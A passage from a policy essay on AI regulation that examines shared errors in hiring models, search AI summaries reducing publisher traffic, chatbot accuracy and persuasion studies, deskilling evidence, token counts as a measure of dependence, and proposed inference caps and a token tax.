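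Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have proposed going further by making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending in a whole sector. That would limit the damage from one bad model or one vendor's outage. But market share is an unreliable guide to shared errors, a point also made in the pymetrics study. A market split evenly among ten vendors would look very competitive even if all ten had built their products on the same language model.

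A labor agency would therefore have to follow applicants from one employer to the next. Large employers in the United States already send workforce data to the government, but the data are aggregated and anonymous, so officials can't use them to track applicants. Bommasani and colleagues' hiring study suggests getting records from the vendors instead. It also asks legislators to consider giving researchers a legal right to access those records, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for data held by large platforms.

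Officials would also have to look at individual jobs. Overall, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and American regulators may investigate discrimination when it is below 0.8. But in about 11% of positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below 0.8, and those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black people.

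### Could a compute rule require diversity?

The training thresholds in EU, California and New York law do not require developers or their customers to use different models. Raising or lowering the thresholds would not change that, because two models can take very different amounts of compute to train and still make the same mistakes. If anything, the most accurate models, which often take the most compute, seem to share the most errors.

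A government could limit each model's share of inference, for example by forbidding any one model from processing more than 40% of the tokens that employers use to screen applicants. Providers could count the tokens, though they would have to know which requests were for hiring. But three models with a third of the market each would satisfy the rule even if they rejected the same people. Governments could also give public computing power to developers that use unusual data or methods. That might produce more varied models, but they would reduce shared failures only if employers used them.

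Compute rules are better suited to outages, because regulators can check where a service runs. They could require a hospital's AI supplier to keep enough backup capacity in a second data center with a different owner and power supply. The hospital could then keep working during a failure like the one in Memphis, but a backup running the same model would make the same medical errors.

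## Is heavy use of AI weakening shared knowledge?

Heavy use of AI could erode shared knowledge by drawing readers away from websites, spreading errors, weakening people's skills, or making their opinions and writing more alike. A cap on inference compute would mainly limit how much text models produce, so it would help most against harms that grow with the amount of text, and less against harms that depend on how capable the models are or how many people use them.

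### Fewer visits to the sources

Google's AI Overviews are short AI-written answers that appear above the ordinary search results. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked on a result in 15% of visits to results pages without an Overview and in 8% of visits to those with one. Overviews may not explain the whole difference, because Google shows them mostly for questions, and a person who only wants to know a date might not have clicked anyway.

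Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up. Overviews came up in 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw the Overview made an average of 0.38 clicks per search on ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people whose Overviews were hidden. That is 23 fewer visits to other websites per 100 such searches, a fall of 38%. PPC Land reports that a revised version of the paper from June puts the fall at 39.8%.

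The two groups searched equally often and were equally satisfied with the results, so the survey detected no benefit to users from the publishers' loss. Clicks on Google's ads didn't change either. Links inside the Overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks, the researchers wrote in ProMarket, so a publisher that appears in an Overview gets little traffic in return.

Many publishers need visits to their sites to earn money. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found display advertising on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited. The paper also mentions The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after losing 90% of its traffic.

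Wikipedia has lost a much smaller share. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles. Google made Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not do so in the European Union until 2025. The average English article went from 4,222 visits a month from search engines to 3,559, a fall of 15.7%. The average German article also fell, from 624 to 557, or 10.8%, so most of the English decline probably had other causes:

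0.843 ÷ 0.892 ≈ 0.945

That leaves a loss of about 5.5%, or roughly 100 million visits a month. A comparison with French articles gives 4.8%. An earlier version of the paper gave a figure of 15%, which other researchers still cite. The effect on people who saw Overviews is probably larger than 5.5%, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If all the lost visits were American, the loss among American readers would be about 14%.

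Wikipedia doesn't sell advertising, so it can survive with fewer readers as long as people keep writing it. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more views than other articles after ChatGPT's release, but its evidence of a fall in edits was inconclusive. According to *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), language models make it easier for editors to start contributing but raise the standard that others expect.

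The evidence is clearer for Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite two studies from 2024 that found fewer questions and less participation there after ChatGPT's release. A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot leaves nothing online for the next person with the same problem. Reddit, by contrast, gained comments and commenters after Google introduced AI Overviews, perhaps because the Overviews often link to it.

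Some researchers worried that a shortage of human writing would also ruin future AI models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on other models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data, an effect known as model collapse. But their experiments mostly replaced the human data with synthetic data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues added synthetic data to the human data instead, the models did not collapse. Developers can keep using the human text they already have, but they will still need people to publish new facts, such as next year's tax rules.

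The number of visits publishers lose depends mostly on how many people see an AI answer by default. Better models add to the loss until their answers are good enough that people stop clicking. The length of the answer matters very little, since two sentences can replace a visit as well as two pages can. Google could probably halve the length of every AI Overview without sending many readers back to publishers.

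### Errors in AI answers

The largest international test of AI news answers comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common failing, with serious problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing (AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*).

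The 20% figure is therefore a better guide than the 45% to how often readers got false information. The broadcasters that graded the answers also compete with AI assistants for audiences, and they didn't grade ordinary search results for comparison. In a like-for-like comparison with a BBC test from earlier in 2025, the EBU and BBC found that the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37%.

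Results from later tests vary, partly because the tests count different things. A Polish replication presented in January had similar results (Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*). In May, Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems, reported on about 12,500 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The headline failure rate was 90%, but Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* also counts a partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet as a failure.

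The British fact-checking charity Full Fact was more positive in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. It asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and got accurate answers to many of them. None of the chatbots repeated the main false claims on the more sensitive political questions. Their mistakes were more often to give out-of-date information or to describe a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, which could still cost somebody a benefit payment.

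For Google's Overviews, the AI company Oumi checked 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026). But the linked websites failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell:

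October: 0.85 × 0.63 ≈ 54%

February: 0.91 × 0.44 ≈ 40%

Readers got more correct answers but could confirm fewer of them by following the links. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and didn't resemble real searches.

Xu and colleagues checked individual claims and got a lower figure. Of 98,020 claims in Overviews from March and April 2026, the cited pages did not support 11%, including 4.1% that they contradicted. The two results may be compatible, because an answer can contain many claims. If each has an 11% chance of lacking support, an answer with seven claims will have at least one unsupported claim 56% of the time. Xu and colleagues also found that the cited websites were generally more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same page.

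Even a low error rate produces many wrong answers at Google's scale. The Star reports Oumi's estimate of tens of millions an hour, based on 5 trillion searches a year. That is about 570 million searches an hour, so a 9% error rate would produce 51 million wrong answers, but only if every search produced an Overview. If 42% of searches did, the rate given by Agarwal and Sen, there would be about 22 million wrong answers an hour. At the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues found for trending searches, there would be 7 million. Real questions may also be easier than Oumi's, which would lower these figures.

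More capable models make errors less often, but the total number of errors can still rise as more people use them. If Google answered two-thirds more questions, the fall in the error rate Oumi measured, from 15% to 9%, would leave the total unchanged. Inference compute is a poor measure of this harm because a wrong date takes only a few tokens. A model that spends more tokens checking its answer may make fewer mistakes, so a tight cap on inference compute could increase the number of errors.

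People may still learn more from an imperfect chatbot than they would without it. In randomized trials with 2,858 people in Britain, participants researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount (UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*). This held even when the researchers told the chatbots to be more persuasive. The sessions were short and covered only a few models, so the trials don't show what happens to people who rely on chatbots for years.

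AI may also help people who struggle to find official information. In two public pilots of a British government assistant, more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions about topics such as taxes, benefits and visas, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). These figures show demand for such a service but don't measure how many people would have found the answer on the website anyway.

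Public trust in news has fallen to 37%, its lowest level since 2015, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Only 10% of people in the same survey used chatbots for news, so chatbots are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline.

### Practicing with AI and working without it

AI usually helps people do a task better while they are using it. To find out whether they have learned anything, researchers have to test them without it.

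*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews experiments, some with around 70 participants and others with more than 750. Several found that AI had little or no effect on learning. In one, students who used ChatGPT or an AI tutor called Iris did better than a control group on an exercise, but a supervised test showed that they had learned no more. In a physics course, three kinds of AI help had effects of between 0.03 and 0.21 standard deviations, none of them statistically significant.

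The review also includes a clear gain among students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor, who scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on an exam they took without AI. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Students with restricted access gained only 0.13 standard deviations, which could have been chance.

Pooling the studies doesn't settle whether AI use helps or harms learning. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies of programming education and found an average gain of 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47. The true average could be anything from a modest loss to a fairly large gain. Some of these studies also let students keep using AI during the test, which measures how well they work with the tool.

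Other experiments did find harm. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) cites one in which AI help improved people's immediate performance but made them less persistent and worse at working alone afterwards. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), an OECD review found several studies in which people did better with AI but no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost access to it. The same paper describes experiments in which people scored higher on logic problems with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done, which could leave them with little reason to practice.

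Surveys that link AI use to weaker critical thinking are less convincing. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, notes that a survey of 666 people was correlational and that another, of 319 knowledge workers, relied on participants' own reports. The correlation in the first survey may arise because people who dislike thinking hard use AI more.

The design of the assistant seems to matter. Schneider (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested feedback that told users what they would lose by letting the AI answer for them. The feedback roughly halved the odds that users asked for the answer and raised their odds of success on a later test without AI by 51%. If half of users would normally have asked for the answer, about a third would with the feedback. A reward for using less help had no effect on either outcome.

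Most of this evidence covers people who are still learning, over a short period. We can learn little from it about an experienced accountant who hands her routine work to AI for ten years, or an office where the last person who did that work by hand has retired.

How much skill people lose depends mainly on which parts of a task they hand over to AI, and more capable models let them hand over more. People who use more tokens can even lose less skill. A student who asks for the solution to a math problem might use 100 tokens, while one who works through it with an AI tutor might use 5,000. A token tax would charge the second student 50 times as much, although she is probably learning more.

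### Effects on writing and opinions

AI can make people's writing both better and more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, 293 people wrote very short stories, some with access to ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories also resembled each other more. Since different models often give similar answers, switching models may not restore much variety. The effect probably depends on how many writers take suggestions from AI, even if a suggestion is only one sentence long.

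AI can also change people's opinions. In an experiment cited by Xu and colleagues, reading AI summaries on mock search pages shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with human persuaders. In four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with AI models or human persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research in advance and could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

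AI's advantage came from how much it wrote and how fast. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

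Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI also raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

Persuasion can also correct mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one experiment in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories and another in which chatbots talked people into them. Small charities and large companies alike could afford a persuasive chatbot, but the companies that build the models would still decide which positions the chatbots argue for.

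Of the effects in this section, persuasion has the clearest link to the volume of output, because AI lost its advantage when its messages were shorter and slower. But the link is to the amount of text in each conversation, which takes little computation to generate. At 294 words a message and about six and a half messages, a conversation is about 1,900 words, or 2,500 tokens. A campaign could generate a million of these conversations with 2.5 billion tokens, not counting what the model reads or any hidden reasoning. That is about 0.01% of the 19 trillion tokens that Epoch estimated OpenAI could generate in a single day in 2025.

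A national cap on inference would therefore hardly restrict such a campaign, but a limit on the length and speed of replies might make it much less persuasive. The campaign would still have to get people to talk to its chatbot, whereas participants in the experiments were paid, and typically chatted for 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of people a message reaches may matter more for mass persuasion than how persuasive each message is.

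## Do token counts show how much society relies on AI?

Token counts measure how much material AI models process, which can increase a great deal without anyone relying on AI more. Their enormous growth therefore doesn't by itself show that society has become more dependent on AI. A regulator who wanted early warning of dependence would probably still start with token counts, because AI companies already keep them for billing, Google occasionally publishes a total, and Chinese officials publish one for the whole country.

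### The published totals

Google's chief executive reports in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) that the company's models processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion a month two years later. About a quarter of the 2026 total came from other companies' requests through Google's APIs. API traffic rose from 19 billion tokens a minute that May to nearly 32 billion in October, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

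China's daily token use rose from 100 billion at the start of 2024 to more than 30 trillion by June 2025, according to National Data Administration figures reported in TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). By June 2026 it had passed 500 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) quotes an estimate from the research newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter worldwide. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, handles far fewer. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a study of OpenRouter's records, reports that the service's volume has grown from about 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion.

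The table converts these figures to trillions of tokens a day, using 30-day months.

| Source of the tokens | Date | As published | Trillions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2024 | 9.7 trillion a month | 0.3 |
| | May 2025 | 480 trillion a month | 16 |
| | July 2025 | 980 trillion a month | 33 |
| | May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 107 |
| Google, APIs only | October 2026 | 32 billion a minute | 46 |
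| China | Start of 2024 | 100 billion a day | 0.1 |
| | June 2025 | 30 trillion a day | 30 |
| | End of 2025 | 100 trillion a day | 100 |
| | March 2026 | 140 trillion a day | 140 |
| | June 2026 | 500 trillion a day | 500 |
| OpenRouter | Late 2025 | 100 trillion a year | 0.3 |
| All providers | Early 2026 | 40 quadrillion a quarter | 440 |

China's total for June is higher than the estimate for the whole world a few months earlier. Rapid growth could explain that, but the Chinese figures also conflict. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, also puts June's use at about 500 trillion tokens a day, according to IT之家's *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿* (2026). CCID, another of the ministry's institutes, puts it at just over 175 trillion, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026). March's figure was 140 trillion, so Chinese use grew by about a quarter in three months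 by CCID's estimate and more than tripled by CAICT's.

The annual total for 2025 is also hard to reconcile with the daily figures. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) gives a total equal to 58 trillion tokens a day. Steady growth from 1 trillion in January to 30 trillion in June and 100 trillion in December would average only about 40 trillion. CGTN (2026) reports that Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, was using more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March, which would leave less than 15% of the national total for everyone else. The Doubao figure probably uses a different definition.

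So the totals are good enough to show very fast growth, but a regulator could not safely compare one country or company with another.

### What a total includes

Xinhua compares the token to the kilowatt-hour, and the comparison is fair for billing. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, goes further and calls token use a key indicator of the value the AI industry creates, according to CnTechPost. But the work behind a token varies a lot, while a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy in any appliance.

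Most published totals seem to combine the tokens a model reads (input) with those it writes (output). If a lawyer uploads a 50,000-token contract and asks when it expires, the total rises by more than 50,000 tokens, nearly all of them input, for an answer of about ten words. Epoch AI uses a ratio of 8,000 input tokens to 1,000 output tokens as typical for general requests, and 25,000 to 1,000 for AI agents. Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second would include about 130 million output tokens at the first ratio and about 46 million at the second.

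Google's total also includes the text of AI Overviews, which have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, many of whom only wanted a list of websites. Pichai doesn't give the Overviews' share of the tokens, so outsiders can't subtract it.

Models also split text into tokens differently. If a developer's new model divides a letter into 1,300 tokens where the old one used 1,000, the company's total rises by 30% even if customers write the same things. Totals are even harder to compare when they cover different media. An industry analyst quoted in Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) notes that making a short drama with AI can use far more tokens than drafting an article.

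Token totals also leave out small open models that people run on their own computers, where no provider counts the tokens. Google's Gemma models, some of which are small enough to run this way, have been downloaded more than 900 million times, according to Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). A Chinese official claims more than 10 billion downloads for China's open models (Global Times, *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion*, 2026). Downloads are an even worse measure of reliance than tokens, since one person may download a model five times and never use it, while a hospital may download it once and run it for years.

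### Ten times the tokens for the same work

Suppose an accounting firm checks 1,000 invoices a month with AI. At first, a bookkeeper pastes each invoice and its order into a chatbot, which reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each invoice, so the firm uses 9 million tokens a month.

The next year it buys an agent that does the check in four steps. The agent reads 15,000 tokens for the first step and writes 1,500, some of them reasoning that the bookkeeper never sees. Before each later step it reads everything again, plus what it has just written and another 2,500 tokens of company records:

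input: 15,000 + 19,000 + 23,000 + 27,000 = 84,000

output: 4 × 1,500 = 6,000

The firm still checks 1,000 invoices a month, but the agent now uses 90,000 tokens on each, or 90 million a month, ten times as many as before. If the same bookkeeper approves each invoice and could do the job without the agent, the firm is no more dependent on AI than it was.

A Chinese state television report carried by 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* attributes the growth in demand for inference partly to agents that search, reread and call other software many times within one task. OpenRouter's records are consistent with this. XAGI Labs' *OpenRouter's State of AI* reports that reasoning models' share of its tokens rose from zero to more than half, and that input quadrupled and output tripled within a year, mostly because of programming. If the input and output figures are averages per request, and OpenRouter's total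 token count grew tenfold over the same period, the number of requests rose only about two and a half times.

In an extreme case, daily token use in Google's internal AI tools for developers rose from half a trillion in March 2026 to more than 3 trillion in May. The amount of work its programmers did and their dependence on AI surely did not grow sixfold in those two months.

China's national total also can't consist mainly of conversations that people read. The country had just over 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026. Even the lower official figure is 250,000 tokens per user per day, about as many as Epoch estimates a person thinks in an eight-hour workday. Much of the total must come from software reading and writing for other software. Some of that software may be essential and some may be a waste of money, but token counts don't distinguish between the two.

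### Surveys of firms and studies of tasks

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they count organizations instead of tokens. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have recently used AI. The sample covers every kind of industry, and a firm's answer doesn't depend on which supplier it uses or change when it switches from a chatbot to an agent.

But a yes-or-no question can't distinguish a bakery that writes its advertisements with AI from an insurer that has handed its claims over to AI. The Chinese finding, reported by Global Times, that more than 30% of larger manufacturers use AI has the same limitation. Adoption figures are most useful for finding the industries where a regulator should ask more detailed questions.

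Studies of what people ask AI to do provide some of that detail. The Anthropic Economic Index separates tasks that people hand over to Claude from tasks they work on with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that this distinction was more informative about young workers' job losses than total use was. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) separates work-related messages from other messages.

Each of these studies covers one company's customers. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) could compare models from more than 60 providers in *State of AI* because OpenRouter handles requests for all of them. They found that programming and creative roleplay were especially common. A token used for roleplay counts the same in any total as one used for payroll, even though someone talking to a fictional companion might well miss the service more than someone running payroll.

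In the same study, users changed models readily. Two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of the open-model tokens in late 2024, but a year later no open model had more than a quarter. This is mildly reassuring about dependence on any one supplier, though OpenRouter's customers are a poor sample because they chose a service whose main attraction is easy switching. A hospital with one AI system built into its patient records might need a year to switch. Two of the study's five authors work for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenRouter.

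None of these studies shows whether people could still do the work themselves. A conversation in which Claude writes a whole report looks the same whether the user is saving an hour or doesn't know how to write one.

### Taking the service away

The most direct test of reliance is to withdraw a service and see what people lose. When Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews from some participants, those people searched as often as the others and were just as satisfied. AI Overviews therefore seems to have created very little reliance, at least over two weeks, even though it is one of the most widely used AI products in the world.

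A larger test came in the spring of 2023, when an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the daily output of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. ChatGPT was only four months old and some Italians could get around the block, so the results are weak evidence of how losing access would affect a company that has since organized its work around AI.

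Accidental outages happen more often but don't last as long. Many people complained when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed in September 2026, but to measure reliance, researchers would need to know what work stopped. They could compare how many claims an insurer settled that day with how many a similar insurer whose AI kept working settled. A short outage can understate reliance if staff postpone tasks until the service returns, or overstate it if they struggle for a day with something they would relearn in a week.

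A regulator need not wait for an accident. Hospitals already test their backup generators, and they could test their staff in much the same way. Suppose a benefits agency normally decides 8,000 claims a day with AI and could manage 10,000 if it had to. It turns the AI off for a day, and its staff decide 2,000. The agency has lost 75% of its normal output and has a backlog of 6,000 claims, which it can clear at 2,000 a day once the AI is back:

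6,000 ÷ (10,000 − 8,000) = 3 days

If its staff could decide only 200 claims in the same drill two years later, the agency would know it had become much more dependent on AI, regardless of how its token bill had changed.

### What a regulator would have to ask for

Providers' totals would be far more useful if they reported input, output and reasoning tokens separately, left out or labeled input that was reread, and distinguished requests that people made from text that appeared automatically. Providers would also need to report the number of requests, broken down by the customer's industry.

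That would still not be enough to warn of dependence, because providers often can't tell what a customer uses AI for. A hospital, however, knows whether it uses AI to schedule surgery or write its newsletter. A regulator could therefore require organizations in critical sectors to report, for each important task, how much of it AI does without human review, how many employees could still do it, and how long the organization would take to recover if the service disappeared.

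A hospital network's monthly figures for scheduling might look like this:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Scheduled without human review | 20% | 90% |
| Employees who can schedule by hand | 40 | 5 |
| Time to restore manual scheduling | 4 hours | 3 weeks |
| Tokens used | 900 million | 450 million |

The network has switched to a more efficient model, so its token use has halved, but it is also losing the ability to manage without AI. A regulator who tracked only tokens would wrongly conclude that the network was relying on AI less.

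These reports would be a burden, so it makes sense to require them only where a failure could seriously hurt people, such as in hospitals, payment systems, utilities and public benefits. An annual survey would probably be enough for other industries. Organizations might exaggerate how quickly they could recover, so they should have to run occasional drills as well as give written answers.

### The cost to privacy

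To find out what people use AI for, a person or program usually has to look at what they typed. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and companies paste in unpublished financial accounts. A government with access to these conversations could learn which newspapers were investigating it.

OpenRouter's method shows how much a regulator could learn with less intrusion. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, a program sorts about 0.25% of requests into categories such as programming or translation. It reads at most the first 1,000 characters of each, keeps no text, and releases only overall counts. The sample includes only customers who have agreed to this in return for lower prices, and the researchers never saw a prompt.

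A sample that small is enough to measure common uses. A 0.25% sample of a billion requests contains 2.5 million, and a task that made up 1% of requests would appear in it about 25,000 times. Rare but important uses are harder to see. A detailed breakdown can also reveal who the users are. If a town has one hospital, a table of AI use by hospitals in that town describes that hospital. Statistical agencies normally withhold figures that cover only a few organizations, but those organizations may be the ones a regulator is most worried about.

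A voluntary sample would probably also miss much of the most sensitive work, because hospitals, law firms and government offices have the strongest reasons to refuse a discount offered in return for letting a program read their requests.

Direct reporting by those organizations would intrude much less on people's privacy. The hospital network's table contains no patient names and no text that anyone typed. A regulator could get everything in it without access to conversations, and could sample requests only for broad studies of how the public uses AI.

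## Would a cap or a tax on inference work?

A government could restrict inference by capping how much companies may use or by taxing it. The effect of either depends on how scarce tokens already are, and they will probably get scarcer without any new law.

### Supply and demand for tokens

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips, a recent generation from Nvidia, could generate. Epoch counted 3.4 million of these chips, which provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It assumed that they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The estimate depends heavily on how much text the model reads before it writes.

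| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Typical use | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | General requests | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | AI agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | Long agent sessions | 500 million |

An agent that rereads a long file before each short answer uses much of its chip time on reading, and each new token takes more computation as the text gets longer. Under the highest figure, an equal share for everyone on Earth would be about 7 million tokens a month, and under the lowest, about 150,000. Epoch checked its calculations against 111 test runs and lowered its estimate for a rack of 72 chips from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second, because real chips never reach their rated speeds.

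Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch calculated that the world would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if every software engineer who uses AI daily matched the very heavy use reported at Apple and Meta. Token use is growing about tenfold a year, judging by Google's totals and an estimate for all providers, while supply is growing only 3.4-fold a year as companies install more and better chips.

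If those rates continue, the time until demand overtakes supply is:

years = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)

If demand is 4 billion and supply is the 6 billion for agents, demand would catch up with supply in about four and a half months. If demand is 200 million and supply is 20 billion, it would take more than four years. For the longest agent sessions, supply would already fall short of the higher demand estimate. Epoch expects a shortage soon, especially for agents, but the range is too wide to establish when it will start. The estimate also leaves out the other 60% of the world's computing power.

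### What a fixed cap would do

Suppose supply and demand are equal today. After a year of growth at Epoch's rates, buyers would want, at current prices, about three tokens for each one available. If a government had frozen supply, they would want ten. A cap would therefore make the shortage worse, and prices would rise until demand fell to match supply.

A fixed cap on chips or FLOP would restrict AI use less as models became more efficient, and Epoch expects small, cheap models to match today's best quickly. A cap that made AI payroll work too expensive this year might allow it again in two years, on a much smaller model. The cap would still restrict the newest and largest models, which need the most computation.

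A cap on tokens would give providers a reason to sell only large-model tokens, which earn more than small-model tokens but would count the same toward the cap. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. A compute cap would favor small models instead, and people who use AI for simple questions would do better under it.

### Who would be rationed first

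If providers sold scarce tokens to the highest bidder, employers would usually outbid people who use AI for themselves. An employer's bid would depend on how much it saves in wages per token. The figures in this table are invented, except for the $50 hourly cost in the debugging example, which comes from earlier.

| Use of AI | Tokens needed | Most the buyer would pay | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
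| Doing an hour of a lawyer's contract review | 500,000 | $200 | $400 |
| Handling an hour of customer calls | 200,000 | $20 | $100 |
| Doing an hour of a programmer's debugging | 1 million | $50 | $50 |
| Tutoring a student for an evening | 100,000 | $2 | $20 |

If a cap pushed the price to $60 per million tokens, the student would lose her tutor and the programmer would keep his work. AI would still replace the lawyer's hours and the call center agent's. Although the most expensive labor is often the most profitable to replace, the cap would protect the agent less than the much better paid programmer, because answering calls takes so few tokens.

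Epoch expects a shortage to have a similar effect even without a cap. Customers willing to pay would face higher prices for the best models, while everyday users would move to smaller ones. According to reports that Epoch cites, some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, 15 times what a ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays in a month. Subscribers may get lower usage limits instead of higher prices. Anthropic has already reduced quotas at peak hours and encouraged people to use Claude at other times.

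Reserving compute for schools and hospitals would protect some users, but a government would still have to decide who gets the extra money that scarcity creates. If a cap raised the price of an hour's debugging from $10 to $50, the provider would collect another $40 for the same computation. A law meant to restrain AI companies and data center owners could make them richer. The government could collect some of that money by auctioning the right to use compute or by imposing a tax.

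### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026, H.R. 10044) in the U.S. House on 6 August with two other Democrats. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, it would tax companies that develop large foundation models, modify them or sell access to them. It would exempt some research and nonprofit uses.

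A company would calculate two amounts each year and pay the larger:

token amount = 2% × market value of the tokens it processed

transaction amount = 3% × revenue from AI services and certain deals with related companies

A company with $100 million in revenue from AI services would owe $3 million on the transaction amount. The token amount would be larger only if the company's tokens were worth more than $150 million, which could happen if it gave a lot of AI away or used a lot itself. Google, for example, shows AI Overviews to people who pay nothing for them. PolicyRisk says the token amount covers tokens a company processes, but *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, refers to tokens that companies sell. If only sales count, the tax might miss most free services.

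In MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times interview, Casar says the two amounts are meant to stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin has asked how anyone would identify a single token for tax purposes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). That would be a serious problem for a fixed tax per token, but it matters less here because both amounts are percentages of a dollar value. If a developer's new model splits the same text into 30% fewer tokens and the price for the work doesn't change, the tax should stay about the same.

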